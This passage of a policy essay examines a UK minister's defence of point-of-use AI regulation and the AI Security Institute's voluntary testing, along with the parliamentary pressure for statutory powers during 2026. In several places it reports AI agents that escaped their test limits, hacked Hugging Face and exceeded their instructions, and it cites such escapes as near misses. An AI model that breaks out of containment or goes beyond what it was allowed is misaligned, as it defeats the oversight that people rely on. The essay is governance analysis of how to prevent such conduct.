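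This does not strictly contradict what he said in September, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still be very worried about it, given the stakes. But in September he said the difficulty of reaching extinction was a reason to concentrate on other things. If he now thinks the possibility deserves that much worry, that difficulty is no longer enough to decide where extinction belongs in his ranking.

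## How he defends the UK approach, and the objections

Until the summer of 2026, Narayan defended the system he had inherited, in which regulators apply existing law to each use of AI and the Institute tests models if their developers agree. He has since promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but has not proposed new powers for the Institute.

### Why he prefers to regulate at the point of use

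Narayan starts from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can sort job applications, assess loans and set prices, and each use carries different risks. In the December 2025 debate, he said the government wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use because that is "where the risk relates and tractable action is most feasible". Laws already cover many of these uses. Equality and data protection law apply when software decides who gets a job or a loan, and competition law applies when companies use algorithms to fix prices.

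In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an organisation had the same legal duties whether it used AI or an older statistical method. He also said that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. The government had proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies would test new products under modified rules while regulators monitored them.

Most of these laws take effect only after something has gone wrong. Narayan answered that the Institute studies models before release and helps developers reduce the risks, and he called the combination "an appropriate starting position". When Chi Onwurah asked whether ministers planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing, he replied that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally". He said he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", though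 he would keep the question under review.

The first part of this argument works well for a bank that uses a biased model. The bank is in Britain, a regulator supervises it, and it can compensate the customers it treated unfairly. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because no regulator supervises terrorists and nobody can undo an epidemic. It also does little to address the agents that went beyond their instructions that summer, because they did so during testing and development, before there was a use to regulate.

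The last step of his argument doesn't follow either. If the Institute has better access than any similar body, it has done well without legal powers. That doesn't make the access secure, and it doesn't help ministers if a company ignores what the Institute finds.

Even on discrimination, the law may achieve less than Narayan suggested. During the December debate Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, told him she knew of no British cases about the kind of algorithmic bias that worried her, and doubted that the present framework would produce any. He offered to look at any gaps she found in equality law, but the problem may instead be that rejected applicants never learn that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased.

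### The April answer on independent assessments

In April 2026 an MP asked what assessment ministers had made of requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with "dangerous offensive capabilities", the kind of AI that fits the argument least well. Narayan replied on 28 April that regulation at the point of use was the right approach for "the vast majority of AI systems". He then described the Institute's role, repeated that it had tested over 30 models, and said its findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment".

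The MP had not asked about the vast majority of AI systems. A system that can carry out serious attacks belongs in the remaining minority if any AI does, and Narayan did not say how to regulate that minority. He also described tests before deployment when the question was about checks before development. This matters because a dangerous model can be stolen from its developer, or escape its controls, before the developer decides to release it. The MP had also asked about mandatory assessments, whereas the Institute's are voluntary. Nothing in his answer shows that the department had assessed the idea.

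### Medicines, missing reviews and Grok

Narayan's critics have had more success when they could ask follow-up questions. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do great good or great harm and need approval before companies can sell them. Narayan said AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", but added that Britain had built the Institute to assess models before release.

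This is a reasonable answer to part of her objection. A regulator can ask whether a medicine serves its stated purpose and what side effects it has, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nobody could run a trial of everything people might do with it. But a regulator could check only whether the model gives dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks, which the Institute already tests, rather than approve every use. Nobody in Britain can act on a bad result, as Narayan conceded. The only advance condition he could think of was in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which limits when organisations may let software make decisions automatically. It applies to the organisation's decision and does not restrict the underlying model.

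Onwurah asked whether the government had finished a regulatory gap analysis, a review of the harms from AI that existing law does not cover. An earlier Commons science committee had asked for one in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" of that kind. He said ministers had instead searched for gaps in particular areas, had found that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and were taking powers to bring them under it. When Onwurah asked if every regulator had reviewed its own gaps, he said he could not speak for those outside his department and offered to write to her.

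He was candid, but his answer damages his case more than any other he gave that day. Regulation at the point of use relies on each regulator having the right powers for its sector, and ministers cannot know that existing law is enough if nobody has checked all the sectors. He told the committee that the testimony of bereaved parents had helped persuade ministers to act quickly on the gap he did find. Those parents' cases had not involved chatbots, but a system that waits for testimony will usually find its gaps late.

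The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, in the Commons on 20 May. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, she said the Institute's testing "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images" and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that the law had made "a number of those instances illegal", that the government would enforce it "very robustly", and that conversations about further policy were continuing.

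He was right that existing law applied. But Dodds had asked about prevention, and enforcement after three million images is a poor substitute. Still, her example is an imperfect test of the Institute, because neither she nor Narayan said whether its scientists had examined Grok, and most of the scientists' published work is on other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A legal duty to submit models for the Institute's tests might not have prevented the images. Prevention would have required a test for that harm and someone with the power to insist on a fix.

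Another MP asked that day whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Narayan listed the rules that apply at the point of use, the new chatbot powers and the Institute, then said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Companies can decline voluntary requirements, so they are not really requirements. None of the mandatory rules he listed dealt with an existential threat, which made this his least adequate reply. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked where the government's AI Bill was. Narayan answered that ministers had delivered 75% of their AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mainly a plan for growth.

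### How his position moved after the summer

Two committee chairs wrote to Narayan in September. Onwurah's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed reports that OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. In his statement on the summer's incidents, published three days later, Narayan explained in detail what had happened but addressed neither question. He said ministers would consider strengthening protections for increasingly autonomous AI through cyber security standards and guidance.

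Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. He apparently believed that Narayan had sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. Narayan replied a week later that he had sent no such letter but had written his article in *The Times*, which he enclosed. His covering letter went further than his February evidence, in which he had seen no reason to reform the Institute. He now wrote that ministers were examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond, and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them.

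At the end of the month he told *Fortune* that testing was "clearly insufficient". This moved him further from his earlier defence, because testing was supposed to make up for the lack of prior approval. He told Ahmed that Britain wanted to lead in drawing up international principles when it chairs the G20, but he didn't ask for legal powers.

On 8 October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, at Imperial College, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He added that the government would not "look to law alone" and would also rely on British science and institutions. This was a change from December 2025, when he had refused to speculate about legislation. But he set no test for when a law would become necessary, so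 critics who believed it already was had no specific commitment to hold him to.

### What he has announced and what he is considering

Narayan announced many measures on 7 September and 12 October, some of them decisions and others only ideas. The table shows which are which.

| Subject | Announced | Only under consideration or in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Biological security and AI agents | £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to agent incidents | How government should respond when agents cause serious harm |
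| Government software | An extension of pilots that used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities | None mentioned |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A Bill already in Parliament to protect essential services | Reporting of near misses, and ways to learn from AI incidents |
| Rules for autonomous AI | Practical advice on agents, published in August | Changes to cyber security standards, a statutory code or official guidance |
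| Verification | None beyond a promise to "explore" it | Using British hardware expertise to check developers' claims |
| G20 presidency in 2027 | AI as a central subject, with the Institute helping to shape technical standards | What members might agree |

The £115 million comes from the Defence Investment Plan, and Narayan did not say how much each programme would get. He said in his October statement that the government software pilots covered 548 code repositories, or stores of program code, in 18 departments. The total number of vulnerabilities found works out at about two and a half per repository. He did not break them down by severity or estimate how many remained, so the total is evidence that the method finds flaws, but not that the departments are now secure.

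This work protects Britain from attackers, including those who use AI, but places no duty on the companies that develop frontier models. The AI Taskforce, which he said was leading the wider programme, coordinates policy but gives the Institute no new powers.

Near-miss reporting could change more. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment and being caught in time. Airlines and their regulators learn much from such incidents, but companies have an obvious motive to keep them quiet. Narayan wrote that ministers were considering how people could identify and report near misses, but he didn't say who would have to report them or to whom. If only hospitals and water companies had to report near misses, the government might still not learn of an agent's escape at an AI laboratory.

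Verification is at an even earlier stage. It is meant to let outsiders confirm what a developer says about how it built or runs a system. That would make an international agreement easier to enforce, because countries could check whether others were keeping to it.

### The case for legal powers

The committees that had questioned ministers wanted them to go further. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its conclusions from the inquiry at which Narayan had appeared. It called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers as well as for the organisations that deploy their systems, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government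 faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. The committee therefore rejected Narayan's defence of regulating AI at the point of use as insufficient.

Byrne's committee concentrated on frontier models. It held a hearing on 13 October, the day after the Imperial College speech, but *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) does not list Narayan among the witnesses. Henry de Zoete, a director of the Institute, appeared with two senior civil servants. Narayan had last given evidence to the committee's predecessor on 8 July, mostly about economic growth and Britain's dependence on foreign technology.

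One exchange that day bears on his claim about unparalleled access. In *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the transcript of the hearing, Byrne said the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks" and asked how Britain could reduce its dependence. Narayan said Britain should first secure enough of the technology it needs, then find more than one supplier, and finally build some of it at home, with computer chips as his main example. This makes sense for chips, but a second supplier cannot give the Institute access to an unreleased model that only Anthropic or OpenAI has.

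In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the committee praised the Institute's work as "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each. Its central argument is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The committee listed the corresponding gaps as the lack of statutory access powers, mandatory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt deployment.

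Events that autumn supported all three points. The Institute lost access to new American models for 17 days. OpenAI took months to tell Australian officials about the Medicare incident. Narayan told developers not to release systems they could not control, but he had no power to stop them.

The committee thought a single Act would not be enough, and suggested combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledged that the main obstacle is the location of most leading developers in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

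The government's formal reply is due in January 2027, two months after publication. In the meantime, on 29 November, the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), sent a warning to Burnham, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They doubted that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. They also wrote that companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. According to the passage in Byrne's transcript, they did not know whether AI would eventually build better AI without any human involvement.

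Burnham, not Narayan, gave the government's response. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs, that he wanted G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

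Several of these aims overlap with the committee's recommendations, and Byrne wrote that Burnham had picked up many of its principles. But Burnham wanted to achieve them by international agreement. At home he only "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including those of schools, hospitals and councils. The government also promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but only to review whether the Bill should cover government services. The changes Burnham announced did not include near-miss reporting.

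A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave a clearer reason for not legislating than Narayan had. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. A company that disliked the law could release its model only in other countries. British hospitals and businesses would lose a useful tool, while criminals abroad could still use the model to attack them. This is a strong objection to a purely British power to stop a release.

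This objection is weaker against compulsory incident reporting, which would be a small burden that developers would be unlikely to leave a large market to avoid. Neither side has a decisive case on access. The Institute lost its access in September even though no British law had provoked the companies, so the voluntary approach had not protected it. But the White House had asked for the delay, and American developers might have put its wishes ahead of a British statute too.

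Reynolds runs one of the two departments where Narayan is a minister. Reynolds's opposition makes a British law on frontier models less likely in the near future, whatever Narayan meant by "wherever necessary".
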